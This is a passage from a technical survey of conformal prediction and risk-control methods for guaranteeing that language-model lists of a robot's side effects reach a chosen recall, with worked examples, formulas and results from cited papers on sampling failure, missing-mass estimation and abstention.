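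This matters on hard problems. On one set of math problems, GPT-4o-mini found a correct answer within 25 draws about 85% of the time. Conformal Language Modeling either finds one setting for all prompts or finds none, and here it answered nothing until the tolerated error rate reached about 20%. Generative Prediction Sets could answer some of the problems at lower error rates and decline the rest.

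For side effects, the same calibration could count draws until every effect on the reference list has appeared, instead of stopping at the first. That number could be much larger. If "slippery floor" appears in 30% of independent draws, seven draws give at least a 90% chance of seeing it, but if the water bowl appears in only 2%, the same chance requires 114 draws.

Declining to answer also changes what the guarantee means. Formally, a method that declines returns the set of all possible texts, which counts as a success because the set contains an acceptable one. If the tolerated error rate is 20% and the method declines half of all cases, it can still fail in 20% of all cases, which is 40% of those it answers.

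*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore aims for a guarantee that covers only the answered cases. This distinction matters more for a robot that carries on without a list when the method declines than for one that stops and asks for help. The paper also objects that the usual tests of acceptability can let through incomplete or misleading responses, in which case the guarantee gives little assurance that the responses are correct.

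Other work deals with cases where no draw is acceptable. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the calibration cases to estimate the lowest error rate achievable with a given number of draws, and limits its guarantee to target error rates above that. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) groups the sampled answers by meaning and derives a similar upper limit on coverage.

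*COPU* (2025) instead adds the true answer to the candidates whenever sampling has missed it. This is possible on a benchmark where the answers are known, but a robot's owner can't add an unknown side effect to the list before the robot acts.

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees recall, which is closer to what a list of side effects needs. The method shortens a document by keeping the sentences that a model scores as important. It sets the score threshold so that, at a chosen rate, the summary retains at least a chosen share of the truly important sentences. Kuwahara and colleagues contrast this with conformal factuality, which aims for precision. In their experiments, they calibrated on only 100 documents per dataset.

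The guarantee covers the selected sentences but not a rewritten version of them. If a language model rewords the summary afterwards, it may drop something important. The same applies to a list of side effects that a model edits before the reviewer sees it.

Summarising also has the advantage that every candidate sentence is already in the document, so a low enough threshold always retains all the important ones. A planned action has no such document, so the model has to generate the candidate side effects itself.

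## How does the guarantee change when every effect should be listed?

The basic conformal method's guarantee covers one effect per task, the one that annotators marked as most important. A reviewer who wants the whole reference list could set a target for average recall, for example that the lists contain 90% of the true effects on average over tasks. Alternatively, the reviewer could set a target for complete lists, for example that 90% of the lists contain every true effect. Each target has its own calibration rule, and a model can meet the target for average recall without ever producing a complete list.

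### Calibrating average recall

The basic method can guarantee average recall if the annotators mark an effect at random from each reference list instead of the most important one. Split conformal prediction then guarantees that the model's list for a new task contains the marked effect with probability at least 1 − α. This probability equals the average recall because, for example, a list with three of the five true effects contains a randomly marked one with probability 3/5.

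*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) uses random draws like this for images with several correct labels. In a test on images of up to two coloured digits, the method reached its 90% target, but some prediction sets contained only one of the two digits.

Marking one random effect ignores the rest of the reference list. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method of the same name that uses the whole list. The method measures how badly a set fails with a number called a loss, rather than checking whether the set contains the right answer. Here the loss is the miss rate. For the mopped floor, it is 1 for an empty list, 0.4 at a threshold of 0.71, 0.2 at 0.80 and 0 at 0.95.

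Let R̂(λ) be the average miss rate over the n calibration tasks when the threshold is λ. The rule is to use the smallest λ for which

(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

If the tasks are exchangeable, the expected miss rate on the next task is then at most α. The term 1/(n+1) covers the worst case, in which the new task's list misses every effect. With n = 199 and α = 0.10, the condition is 0.995 · R̂(λ) + 0.005 ≤ 0.10, so the calibration miss rate must be at most 9.55%. With the robot owner's nine tasks and α = 0.2, it must be at most 11.1%. As in split conformal prediction, a limit of 10% requires at least nine calibration tasks.

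The proof uses the smallest threshold, λ′, at which the average miss rate across all n+1 tasks, including the new one, is at most α. Finding λ′ would require the new task's reference list, so it is used only in the proof. The order of the tasks doesn't affect λ′, and each task is equally likely to be the new one. The new task's expected miss rate at λ′ is therefore the average across all n+1 tasks, which is at most α.

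The owner can't compute λ′, but the rule treats the new task as the worst case, so its threshold is at least as high as λ′. Raising the threshold only adds entries, so the expected miss rate at the rule's threshold is also at most α.

The proof also requires that the longest list the model can give misses at most a fraction α of the effects on every task. This requirement fails if the model never generates some of the effects.

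If the loss can only be 0 or 1, the rule reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the rule is at most slightly too cautious, because the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n+1) for independent tasks with smoothly varying scores. With 199 tasks and α = 0.10, the expected loss therefore lies between 9% and 10%.

Their experiments agree with the theory. In one, a model identified objects in photographs, choosing from 80 kinds. With 4,000 calibration photographs and a 10% limit on the miss rate, the miss rate averaged 9.96% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. In another, a model marked the polyp pixels in images of the gut. With 1,000 calibration images, it missed an average of 9.87% of those pixels. In both experiments the candidates included every true item, because the model could choose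 from all 80 kinds of object in the first and every pixel of the image in the second.

### Calibrating complete lists

For complete lists, the operator can give each task the score of its worst-scoring true effect, as Yuan and colleagues did. For the mopped floor, that effect is the water bowl, which scores 0.95. Split conformal prediction then guarantees that the list for a new task contains every effect on its reference list with probability at least 1 − α.

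With n = 199 and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 180th smallest score, since 200 × 0.9 = 180. This leaves 19 tasks with higher scores. A task's score is infinite if one of its effects never enters the list at any threshold. The method still gives a finite threshold with up to 19 such tasks, but with 20, the 180th smallest score is infinite.

An operator can also require a list to include only a share β of the effects, as Kuwahara and colleagues do for the important sentences of a document. With β = 0.8, a list would need four of the five effects of mopping, so the task's score would be 0.78 instead of 0.95. Lowering the share may make no difference for short reference lists. If a task has three effects, the list still needs all three, because 80% of three is 2.4, which rounds up to three.

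### How the two targets differ

Suppose a robot carries out 100 tasks, each with ten side effects. The table shows three ways its lists could miss 100 of the 1,000 effects.

| What the lists miss | Average recall | Complete lists |
|---|---|---|
| Every list lacks one effect | 90% | 0% |
| Twenty lists lack five effects each | 90% | 80% |
| Ten lists lack all ten effects | 90% | 90% |

All three cases meet a target of 90% average recall. In the first, the owner never sees a complete list, and the high recall helps little if the missing effect is always the wet cable. In the last, the owner gets no warning on ten tasks.

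A guarantee that 90% of lists are complete also guarantees an average recall of at least 90%, because the complete lists alone contribute that much. Using average recall to guarantee that 90% of lists are complete requires a much higher recall target. If every task has ten effects, an incomplete list misses at least 10% of them, so an average miss rate of 1% means at most 10% of lists are incomplete. The owner would therefore need to calibrate for 99% average recall. With 199 calibration tasks, the average miss rate on those tasks would have to be at most 0.5%.

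Tasks with no side effects complicate both targets. Recall is undefined for them, and the natural convention is to count their miss rate as zero. If half of all tasks have no side effects, an overall miss rate of 10% allows a miss rate of 20% on the other half. An operator can avoid this by calibrating only on tasks with at least one recorded effect, but the guarantee then covers only new tasks of that kind.

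A reviewer would want complete lists, but one obscure effect in each task, such as the displaced water bowl, is enough to raise the threshold and fill the lists with false entries. Both targets give a wet cable and a moved chair the same weight unless the operator changes the loss to reflect severity.

### A guarantee for the threshold in use

Both guarantees are marginal, so an owner with an unlucky calibration set may do worse than the target. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates et al., 2021) extends the two-parameter guarantee to the true average of a loss such as the miss rate.

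Their method computes an upper confidence bound on the true loss at each threshold. It then chooses the smallest threshold for which the bound is below α there and at every higher threshold. Because raising the threshold never increases the loss, the search doesn't need a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds, but the tasks must be independent.

A simple bound from Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured miss rate, the same margin as in Vovk's recipe. With 199 tasks and δ = 0.05, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, which leaves 1.3 points of the 10% limit for the measured miss rate. When every effect must be listed, each task either passes or fails, so the owner can use exact binomial probabilities instead. The threshold then rises from the 180th to the 187th smallest score.

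| Target, with 199 tasks | Marginal guarantee | Guarantee with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% average recall | calibration miss rate at most 9.55% | at most 1.3% |
| 90% complete lists | at most 19 incomplete lists | at most 12 |

The 1.3% is so low partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread of miss rates. With 1,000 tasks instead of 199, the figure would be 6.1%. A Bernstein bound uses the measured spread, and if the miss rates had a standard deviation of 0.1 across 199 tasks, it would allow about 3.7%.

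*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared such bounds on 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 of them and the Bernstein bound 72. A newer bound, which treats the calibration cases as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is too high, certified 80. A better bound can therefore save some calibration data, but most combinations failed because the models made too many errors.

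### Why a longer list must never be worse

Conformal risk control assumes that the loss never rises as the threshold rises. The miss rate meets this condition if raising the threshold only adds entries to the list from a single pool of scored candidates.

It may not hold if the operator sets the list's length in the prompt, for example by asking for "about 40 side effects", and the model writes a fresh list each time. The list of 40 may then lack the wet cable even though the list of 30 contained it.

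The search for a threshold can then succeed by luck. In an extreme case, every list at every setting is equally likely to be complete or empty. With nine tasks and α = 0.2, a setting passes if at most one of the nine lists is empty, which happens by chance about 2% of the time. Among a thousand settings, around twenty would pass, and each would still produce an empty list for half of new tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user set.

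They also restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This makes the method very cautious unless the original loss already nearly met the condition.

Several papers from 2026 relax the condition. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues require, roughly, that the result improves on average, rather than in every case, as the setting becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a fixed grid of thresholds if the calibration set is large enough relative to the grid. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also covers methods with several settings.

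These results matter most to an operator who also wants to control precision, because precision can rise or fall as a list grows. In the kitchen example, it falls from 1 to 0.75 when the smell of detergent is added, then rises to 0.8 when the wet cable is added. For recall alone, the simplest solution is to collect all the candidates first, so that loosening the threshold only adds candidates to the list.

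### Treating the whole list as one answer

A problem is "multilabel" when a case can have several correct labels at once. *Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) applies conformal prediction to such problems by treating the whole collection of correct labels as one answer. A prediction set made up of whole lists can be very large, because six candidate effects can form 64 different lists and twenty can form more than a million.

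Their solution is to describe the prediction set with two lists. The inner list contains the labels that belong to every answer in the set, and the outer list contains those that belong to at least one. At the chosen rate, the true list includes everything on the inner list and nothing outside the outer one. For the mopped floor, the inner list might be "slippery floor" and "wet rug", and the outer list might be all six candidates. This leaves four uncertain effects, so there are 16 possible lists.

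An outer list of side effects would be complete at the chosen rate, which is what the reviewer needs. The inner list also separates nearly certain effects from merely possible ones, which the complete-list method does not do.

Cauchois and colleagues also build classifiers that account for which labels tend to occur together. This would suit side effects well. If the rug is wet, water has spread beyond the bare floor, so the cable is more likely to be wet too.

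In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022) take the opposite approach, limiting the number of false entries and then including as many true ones as they can. Their method works with any number of correct answers, including none, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum recall. It suits a reviewer with little time better than one who must not miss a hazard such as a wet cable.

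### Recall in summaries and retrieved evidence

Kuwahara and colleagues' experiments on document summaries are the closest tests of such a guarantee. They split the data at random 400 times, with 100 calibration documents in each split, and average coverage stayed close to the range the theorem predicts, between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/101.

The summaries were long, though. The table shows the results when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the sentences and the target was to keep at least 80% of the important ones in at least 80% of documents.

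| Documents | Important sentences | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 37% |
| Customer-service chats | 27% | 49% |
| News articles | 10% | 26% |
| Science papers, main parts only | 6% | 41% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 81% | 14% |

An average earnings call had 46 sentences, of which four or five were important, but the summary had to keep about 29 sentences to meet the target. The model often gave at least one important sentence a low score, so the threshold had to let in many unimportant ones. The same may well happen with side effects, since the obscure ones are the hardest to rank and a list isn't complete without them.

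Asking a model to be thorough produced shorter summaries than the conformal method but was less reliable. Kuwahara and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini ten examples and told it to retain at least a given share of the important information in earnings calls. Only 55% to 70% of its summaries did so, while the conformal method aimed for 80%. An instruction such as "list at least 90% of the side effects" could fall short in the same way, although a newer model might follow it better.

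Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, tested the same guarantee on seven tasks, including finding the sentences needed to answer a question that depends on several facts, evidence in reports of medical trials, and private information in medical records. With 100 calibration cases per task, average coverage was within one percentage point of the target on every task. A single operator's coverage would vary more, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points at an 80% target if the cases are independent.

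Huang and colleagues also shortened the retained text by up to about half without losing coverage. Instead of one handwritten prompt, they used four prompts with different worked examples and averaged the four scores. This helps when the prompts underrate different effects. Suppose one prompt rates the wet cable at 0.1 and the water bowl at 0.6, while another rates them at 0.7 and 0.2. To include both effects, the threshold would have to be 0.1 with the first prompt alone or 0.2 with the second. The average is 0.4 for each effect, so a stricter threshold of 0.4 includes both.

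If the same effect had the lowest rating under both prompts, averaging the ratings could not beat using the better prompt alone. The gains also shrink as more prompts are averaged. Huang and colleagues prove that adding one more prompt improves the result by an amount at most proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of prompts.

The amount of irrelevant text included still depends on how well the method ranks sentences. The medical trial reports had 155 sentences on average, and only 2% of those were relevant. Even the four-prompt method had an average precision of only 0.30 on these reports, compared with 0.84 on the question-answering task. (Average precision is 1 when every relevant sentence ranks above every irrelevant one.) The coverage guarantee held on both tasks, but the medical results included more irrelevant text.

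### When the model writes the entries itself

Extraction is closer to listing side effects than sentence selection is, because the model has to write the entries, though it can still copy them from a text.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) includes side effects in the ordinary medical sense. GPT-4.1 extracted entries from 1,000 American drug labels, including 63,442 entries from the sections on adverse reactions. A second model checked the entries against the labels, and about 98.7% of those from the adverse-reaction sections were fully supported. This figure measures precision. Recall is unknown, because the check covered only what GPT-4.1 had extracted and could not find reactions it had overlooked.

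Shrestha and Kim could measure recall on 100 chest X-ray reports because physicians had annotated every finding. GPT-4.1 found 86% of the annotated items and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, found 82%, but neither figure is guaranteed. The method then set a threshold to keep false entries below 10%. This removed more than half of GPT-4.1's correct entries, which implies that its recall fell to about 38%. Llama 4 Maverick's implied recall fell to about 67%.

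The filtered lists also fell slightly short of the 90% precision target, with 88% of GPT-4.1's entries and 87% of Llama's correct. The rule accepted the lowest threshold at which the calibration entries met the limit, with no margin for chance. The share of false entries doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises, so a threshold could pass by luck.

Kotte tested several tasks, including extracting the names of people, places and organisations from text, with a loss that combined missed and false entries. On one collection of news articles, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24. To meet a limit of 0.10, the system has to withhold some of its answers, whatever the calibration method. Even if every withheld answer had the maximum loss of 1, the system would have to withhold at least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%, of its answers. For a model with 3 billion parameters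 and a loss of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%.

These were open models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones should have lower losses. But the arithmetic is the same for any model, and an operator can do it before calibration. If the longest lists a model can write still miss 24% of the side effects on average, the robot would have to go without a list on at least 15.6% of its tasks to meet a limit of 10%.

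### The nearest work on side effects and hazards

Half a dozen searches of preprints and medical papers up to October 2026 found no study that calibrates a list of side effects, hazards or consequences to a chosen recall, but that is too few searches to rule one out. Such a study wouldn't need new theory, since it could apply either calibration rule to a few hundred actions with reference lists of their effects. The closest work has some of what such a study would need.

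*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) has a language model carry out STPA, a method that safety engineers use to trace possible accidents back to unsafe commands. When the system used Claude Opus 4.8 to analyse itself, it listed 15 hazards and 156 unsafe commands. Every hazard was linked to at least one command, and every command to a hazard and a safety rule. But the program creates these links by design, so they make the analysis complete only in the same limited way as a planner's effect axioms. They can't reveal a hazard that the model left out.

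*RECALL-MM* (2025) compares predicted hazards with records of American consumer product recalls. It asks a model to choose all the hazards that apply from a fixed list of ten. The dataset records only one hazard per product, and a prediction counts as correct if it includes that hazard, so a model that always chose all ten would get a perfect score. An operator could run basic split conformal prediction on this data, but could not measure what share of a product's hazards the model listed.

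*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng et al., 2026) applies conformal prediction to the actions of software agents. The method takes the record of a failed run and returns a set of steps that contains the decisive error at a chosen rate. Each run has only one such error, which is already in the record, whereas a list of side effects has to name several changes before any of them has happened.

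## What if the model never generates the effect?

A conformal threshold can only select from the effects that a model has generated. In the kitchen example, the displaced water bowl had a score of 0.95, so a high enough threshold completed the list. If the model had never generated the bowl, recall could not have exceeded 0.8 at any threshold. Past tasks can show how often this happens and how much it weakens the guarantee, but they can't supply the missing effect.

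### The cap on samples

Conformal Language Modeling draws responses until its confidence in the set is high enough or it reaches a maximum number of draws, which Quach and colleagues set at 20 in all their experiments. This cap ensures that the program stops, but it makes some error rates impossible to achieve. Every returned set comes from the first 20 draws, so if none of those draws is acceptable for 15% of prompts, every combination of thresholds fails on at least 15% of prompts.

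The limit is tighter in practice because a setting also has to pass a statistical test. In the earlier example with 100 calibration cases and a 20% error rate, a setting could fail on at most 13 cases. If 14 of the 100 prompts have no acceptable response in 20 draws, no setting passes and the method returns nothing, even though 14% is below 20%. Quach and colleagues note that a smaller cap on draws narrows the range of achievable error rates. They also average their efficiency results over only the achievable rates.

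Whether a higher cap helps depends on how often the model generates the missing item. The table assumes that each draw names one side effect and that the draws are independent.

| Chance of naming the effect in one draw | Named within 5 draws | Within 20 draws | Within 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

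Raising the cap from 20 draws to 100 makes an effect with a 2% chance per draw much more likely to appear, but it doesn't help if the effect has no chance. If the water bowl hasn't appeared after 20 draws, nobody can tell which case applies, since an effect with a 2% chance per draw would still be missing about two times out of three.

### Sampling failure and wrongful removal

A method that samples answers and then filters them can fail in two ways. In a sampling failure, a fixed number of draws never produces an acceptable answer. In a wrongful removal, the draws include an acceptable answer but the filter deletes it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, bound the two risks separately. The total is

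P(failure) = P(sampling failure) + P(wrongful removal, given an acceptable sample) × P(acceptable sample).

To bound sampling failure, they draw the same number of answers for each of N calibration questions and record the share F of questions with no acceptable answer. If the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, then

P(sampling failure) ≤ the expected value of (N·F + 1)/(N + 1).

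The formula holds because each of the N+1 questions is equally likely to be the new one, so the new question's chance of failure equals the expected share of failures among all N+1. The calibration questions contribute N·F failures, and the new question contributes at most one. Conformal risk control adds the same worst-case term. With 199 calibration questions and nine failures, the formula gives 10/200, or 5%. The guarantee is marginal, so the 5% from one calibration set could be below the true rate.

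For the filter, Hu and colleagues group the sampled answers by meaning. An answer's score is one minus its group's share of the samples, so an answer that appears in 15 of 20 samples scores 0.25. They set the threshold at the ordinary conformal quantile of the true answers' scores, for an error rate α. They keep calibration questions with no acceptable sample, which earlier methods discarded, and give the true answers to those questions the maximum score of 1. If more than about a fraction α of the calibration questions have no acceptable sample, the threshold becomes 1 and the filter removes nothing.

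If sampling fails with probability s, the total failure rate is at most s + α(1 − s). The factor 1 − s appears because the filter can only remove an acceptable answer if the model has generated one.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They split the questions in half at random 500 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. An answer counted as acceptable if its similarity to the reference answer was above 0.6, and the rates depend heavily on this cut-off.

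| Samples per question | Sampling failures | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.86% | 4.91% |
| 10 | 3.40% | 3.44% |
| 15 | 2.79% | 2.82% |
| 20 | 2.35% | 2.39% |

The bound is very close to the measured rate because each calibration half had about 4,000 questions. Going from five to ten samples lowered the failure rate by 1.5 percentage points, but going from 15 to 20 lowered it by only 0.4. With α = 10%, the limit on the total failure rate is 14.4% for five samples and 12.2% for 20.

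Using a better model helped more than drawing more samples. Under a stricter matching rule, the 8B model failed on 10.7% of questions with 20 samples, while the 70B version failed on 6.9% with five. Newer models should fail less often on trivia, but that doesn't show how often they would miss a side effect.

The sampling settings can also make an answer impossible for the model to generate. Hu and colleagues used a common setting that limits the model's choice at each step to the most likely word pieces that together make up 90% of the probability. This keeps out a lot of nonsense, but it can reduce a rare answer's small chance to zero.

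### An extra assumption in the filter

The bound on sampling failure requires only that the questions be exchangeable, but the general proof for the filter requires more because it compares two kinds of score. The calibration scores are those of the true answers to all N questions, including questions where sampling failed. The new question's score is that of its best-scoring acceptable sample, so it exists only if sampling succeeded. Hu and colleagues assume that these scores are exchangeable once sampling has succeeded on the new question, which doesn't follow from the questions being exchangeable.

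One suggested check is to compare the true answer's score with the best acceptable sample's score on calibration questions where sampling succeeded. If the scores differ systematically, the assumption is doubtful, but a close match doesn't prove it.

The paper also gives a simpler argument for the frequency score used in its experiments. Calibrating only on the questions where sampling succeeded gives a valid threshold for new questions of the same kind. Adding the failed questions back adds only scores of 1, the maximum, so the threshold cannot fall, and every answer it kept before is still kept. This argument doesn't need the extra assumption, provided that the true answer and the matching samples receive the same score.

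### Choosing the number of samples

MiRD measures the failure rate for a number of samples the user has already chosen. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) instead calibrates the number of samples to meet a target failure rate, and gives a high-probability guarantee rather than an average one.

For each possible number of samples up to a cap, SAFER counts the calibration questions for which no sampled answer is acceptable. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true failure rate. At the 5% level, this bound is the highest failure rate that would produce a count at least that low with a probability of at least 5%. SAFER uses the smallest number of samples whose bound is within the target. If no number up to the cap meets the target, it abstains.

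With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, this allows at most 38 sampling failures, while a rule that guarantees the target only on average would allow 49. The stricter limit ensures that at least 95% of calibrations produce a number of samples that meets the target.

SAFER then filters the samples with conformal risk control, calibrated only on questions where sampling succeeded. If the targets are 5% for sampling failure and 10% for wrongful removal, the limit on total failure is 14.5%. On TriviaQA, five open models had average failure rates between 12.5% and 13.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

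Wang and colleagues state the 95% confidence for the whole procedure, but their proof supports it only for the sampling stage. The filtering stage uses conformal risk control, which limits the error only on average over calibration sets, so a filter calibrated on one unlucky set could still remove too many correct answers.

TRON, an earlier method, assumes that sampling will eventually produce an acceptable answer to every question. In SAFER's comparison of the two methods on TriviaQA, TRON had a failure rate above 6% with the model OpenChat-3.5, against a target of 3%. SAFER met its targets on the same data because it counts the questions that the model couldn't answer within the sampling cap.

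### From single answers to lists

Applying MiRD and SAFER to lists of side effects is an inference, because both look for one acceptable answer. A list's miss rate can still be split into the same two parts, the share of true effects the model never generated and the share it generated but the threshold removed. Suppose the model generated everything on the kitchen's reference list except the water bowl, and a threshold of 0.71 then removed the wet cable. Each loss adds 0.2, for a total miss rate of 0.4.

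The proof of MiRD's sampling bound also works for the share of effects that the model never generated, because it assumes only that the loss lies between 0 and 1. An operator could calculate this share for each calibration task, average the shares and add the same worst-case term.

Conformal risk control can count an effect the model never generated as missed at every threshold and calibrate the total miss rate, so the operator wouldn't need MiRD's second assumption. With 199 tasks and a 10% limit, the miss rate on the calibration tasks can be at most 9.55%. If the model never generates 6% of the effects, that leaves 3.55 percentage points for effects the threshold removes.

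The guarantee on the average miss rate requires even the longest possible list to stay within the limit on every task. In the kitchen, that list would exceed the limit, because any list without the water bowl has a miss rate of at least 0.2. The operator can restore the guarantee by withholding all lists when no threshold passes calibration and counting each withheld list as having no misses, but the guarantee may then hold only because the owner receives no lists.

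Complete lists are much harder to guarantee than single answers. In the TriviaQA test, 20 samples failed to produce the answer 2.35% of the time. If a task had ten side effects, and the samples missed each one independently at that rate, 21% of the lists would be incomplete before any filtering. The number of samples SAFER chooses would also depend mostly on the effects that are hardest to generate. SAFER would have to keep sampling until enough tasks had all their effects, long after easier effects like the slippery floor had appeared.

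### Estimating what the model has yet to generate

MiRD and SAFER describe failure rates across many tasks, but the owner of the mopping robot also wants to know whether this particular list is likely to be incomplete. The owner can get some evidence from how often recent samples added new statements. If the last twenty only repeated earlier ones, the next will probably do the same, but more new statements are likely if several of those samples added one.

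The missing mass is the probability that the next draw is a statement not seen so far. The classic Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of distinct statements seen exactly once, N₁, by the number of draws, t. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose the robot's model names one side effect per draw, and a program groups the results of 40 draws by meaning.

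| Statement | Times generated |
|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 12 |
| Wet rug | 8 |
| Moved chairs | 6 |
| Smell of detergent | 4 |
| Two other statements | 2 each |
| Six other statements, including wet cable | 1 each |

Six of the 40 draws produced a statement that appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is 6/40, or 15%. This is the chance that a draw picked at random from the 40 would have produced a new statement if it had come last. Six of the draws would have, because for each of them, none of the other 39 produced the same statement.

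The estimate is a probability, not a count of effects. A missing mass of 15% could belong to one common statement that happened not to appear or to a hundred rare ones. The estimate also doesn't show how serious the unseen effects are.

### When to stop drawing

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use the missing mass to decide how many samples to draw and what to include in the prediction set. They call their method Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ).

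CPQ keeps drawing while another draw is likely to reduce the missing mass by enough. Suppose a statement has probability p in each draw. The chance that it is still unseen after t draws and appears on the next one is p(1 − p)ᵗ, and the missing mass then falls by p. The expected fall is therefore the sum of p²(1 − p)ᵗ over all statements. The expected number of statements seen exactly twice involves almost the same sum, so Noorani and colleagues estimate the fall as 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number seen exactly twice so far.

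In the kitchen, two statements appear exactly twice, so the estimated fall from the next draw is 4/1,600, or 0.25 percentage points. The program stops if the estimated fall is below a cut-off. Noorani and colleagues set the cut-off on a separate part of the calibration data so that the average number of draws stays within a set limit. Hard prompts can then receive more draws than easy ones.

The estimated fall in missing mass from another draw is zero if 40 draws have produced the same four statements ten times each, and also if they have produced 40 different statements. In the second case, the estimated missing mass is 100%, but each new draw removes very little of it. Stopping makes sense if the number of draws is limited, but the list could be far from complete. Noorani and colleagues also warn that their estimates can be noisy when there are very few draws.

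### The "everything else" label

CPQ adds one more candidate, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model hasn't generated. A set that includes this label counts as correct if the true answer isn't among the samples. The label is uninformative, though, so CPQ is designed to use it as rarely as possible.

Each generated answer gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to one minus its estimated probability. The label "everything else" gets a score between 1 and 2, equal to two minus the estimated missing mass. It therefore enters the set after all the generated answers, and sooner when the missing mass is large. In the kitchen example, the estimated missing mass is 0.15, so the label's score is 2 − 0.15 = 1.85.

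Split conformal prediction sets the threshold as usual, but if the model never generated a calibration case's true answer, that case gets the score of the label "everything else". A new prediction set then contains the true answer, or "everything else" if the model didn't generate that answer, with probability at least 1 − α.

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, on three kinds of problems. They added the label to the older methods to see how often each would have needed it, and gave CPQ the same average number of draws. The percentages are averages over 50 random splits.

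| Problems | Coverage target | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes from drawing commands | 60% | 40% of sets with the label | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

CPQ met its coverage target on average in all three tests. Its advantage was large for shapes and mathematics but modest for dates. The datasets had only 250 to 300 problems each, and the results varied considerably between splits. For mathematics, the share of sets containing the label had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The models were Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, both much weaker than current models.

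### What the model omits and what the world does

The Good–Turing estimate covers only effects the model could still generate, so it can miss effects the action may cause. Suppose the 40 draws had produced only the slippery floor, the wet rug, the moved chairs and the smell of detergent, ten times each. The estimated missing mass would be zero, but the cable would still be wet and the water bowl out of place. If the model never generates these two effects, drawing more samples would make the estimate look more trustworthy without revealing them.

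The estimate can also be too high. A model that keeps generating new, unlikely effects will have a large missing mass even if its list already contains every true one. The same happens if the grouping program treats "damp rug" and "wet rug" as different statements.

Noorani and colleagues derive their best stopping rule and best scores by assuming that the model generates answers with their true probabilities. The coverage guarantee doesn't need this assumption, because the calibration cases have real labels. A calibration case gets the maximum score, 2, if the model misses the true answer while its missing mass appears to be zero. With 199 calibration cases and a 90% target, 20 such cases raise the threshold to 2, and every new set then includes "everything else".

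Calibration on real labels therefore keeps the coverage valid by adding the label more often. It doesn't help the model find the wet cable, and it can't identify the tasks where the model is confidently wrong. The label has the same score in an easy kitchen as in one with a hidden cable if the missing mass is zero in both.

Using CPQ for lists is again an inference. An operator could give each calibration task the score of its worst-scoring true effect, or the score of "everything else" if the model failed to generate one or more of the true effects. At the chosen rate, a new list would either contain every effect on the reference list or carry a warning that something may be missing. The owner learns nothing from a warning that appears every time, as with the entry "a side effect not listed here".

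The Good–Turing estimate also requires separate draws that can repeat one another. If the model writes 40 side effects in one response, it will rarely repeat one, so nearly all of them will appear only once and the estimate will be close to 100%. The operator can instead treat each whole list as one draw and count the effects that appear in only one list. Six such effects across 20 lists would suggest that the next list will add 6/20, or 0.3, new effects on average.

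### How often the robot must go without a list

If the lists miss too much, the operator can withhold some of them and guarantee only the rest. Kotte proves a lower limit on how many must be withheld, and the earlier figures for extracting names from news articles came from that limit. The proof covers any loss between 0 and 1, so it applies unchanged to a miss rate, although Kotte didn't test lists of side effects.

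Let μ be the average miss rate when the robot provides a list for every action, and let α be the highest average miss rate allowed for the lists it actually provides. Suppose it provides a list for a share p of actions. These lists contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld lists contribute at most 1 − p, because no list can miss more than everything. So

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives

share of actions without a list = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

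With a base miss rate of 30% and a target of 10%, the robot must withhold its list for at least 22% of its actions (0.20/0.90). More calibration data or a tighter statistical bound can't reduce this minimum.

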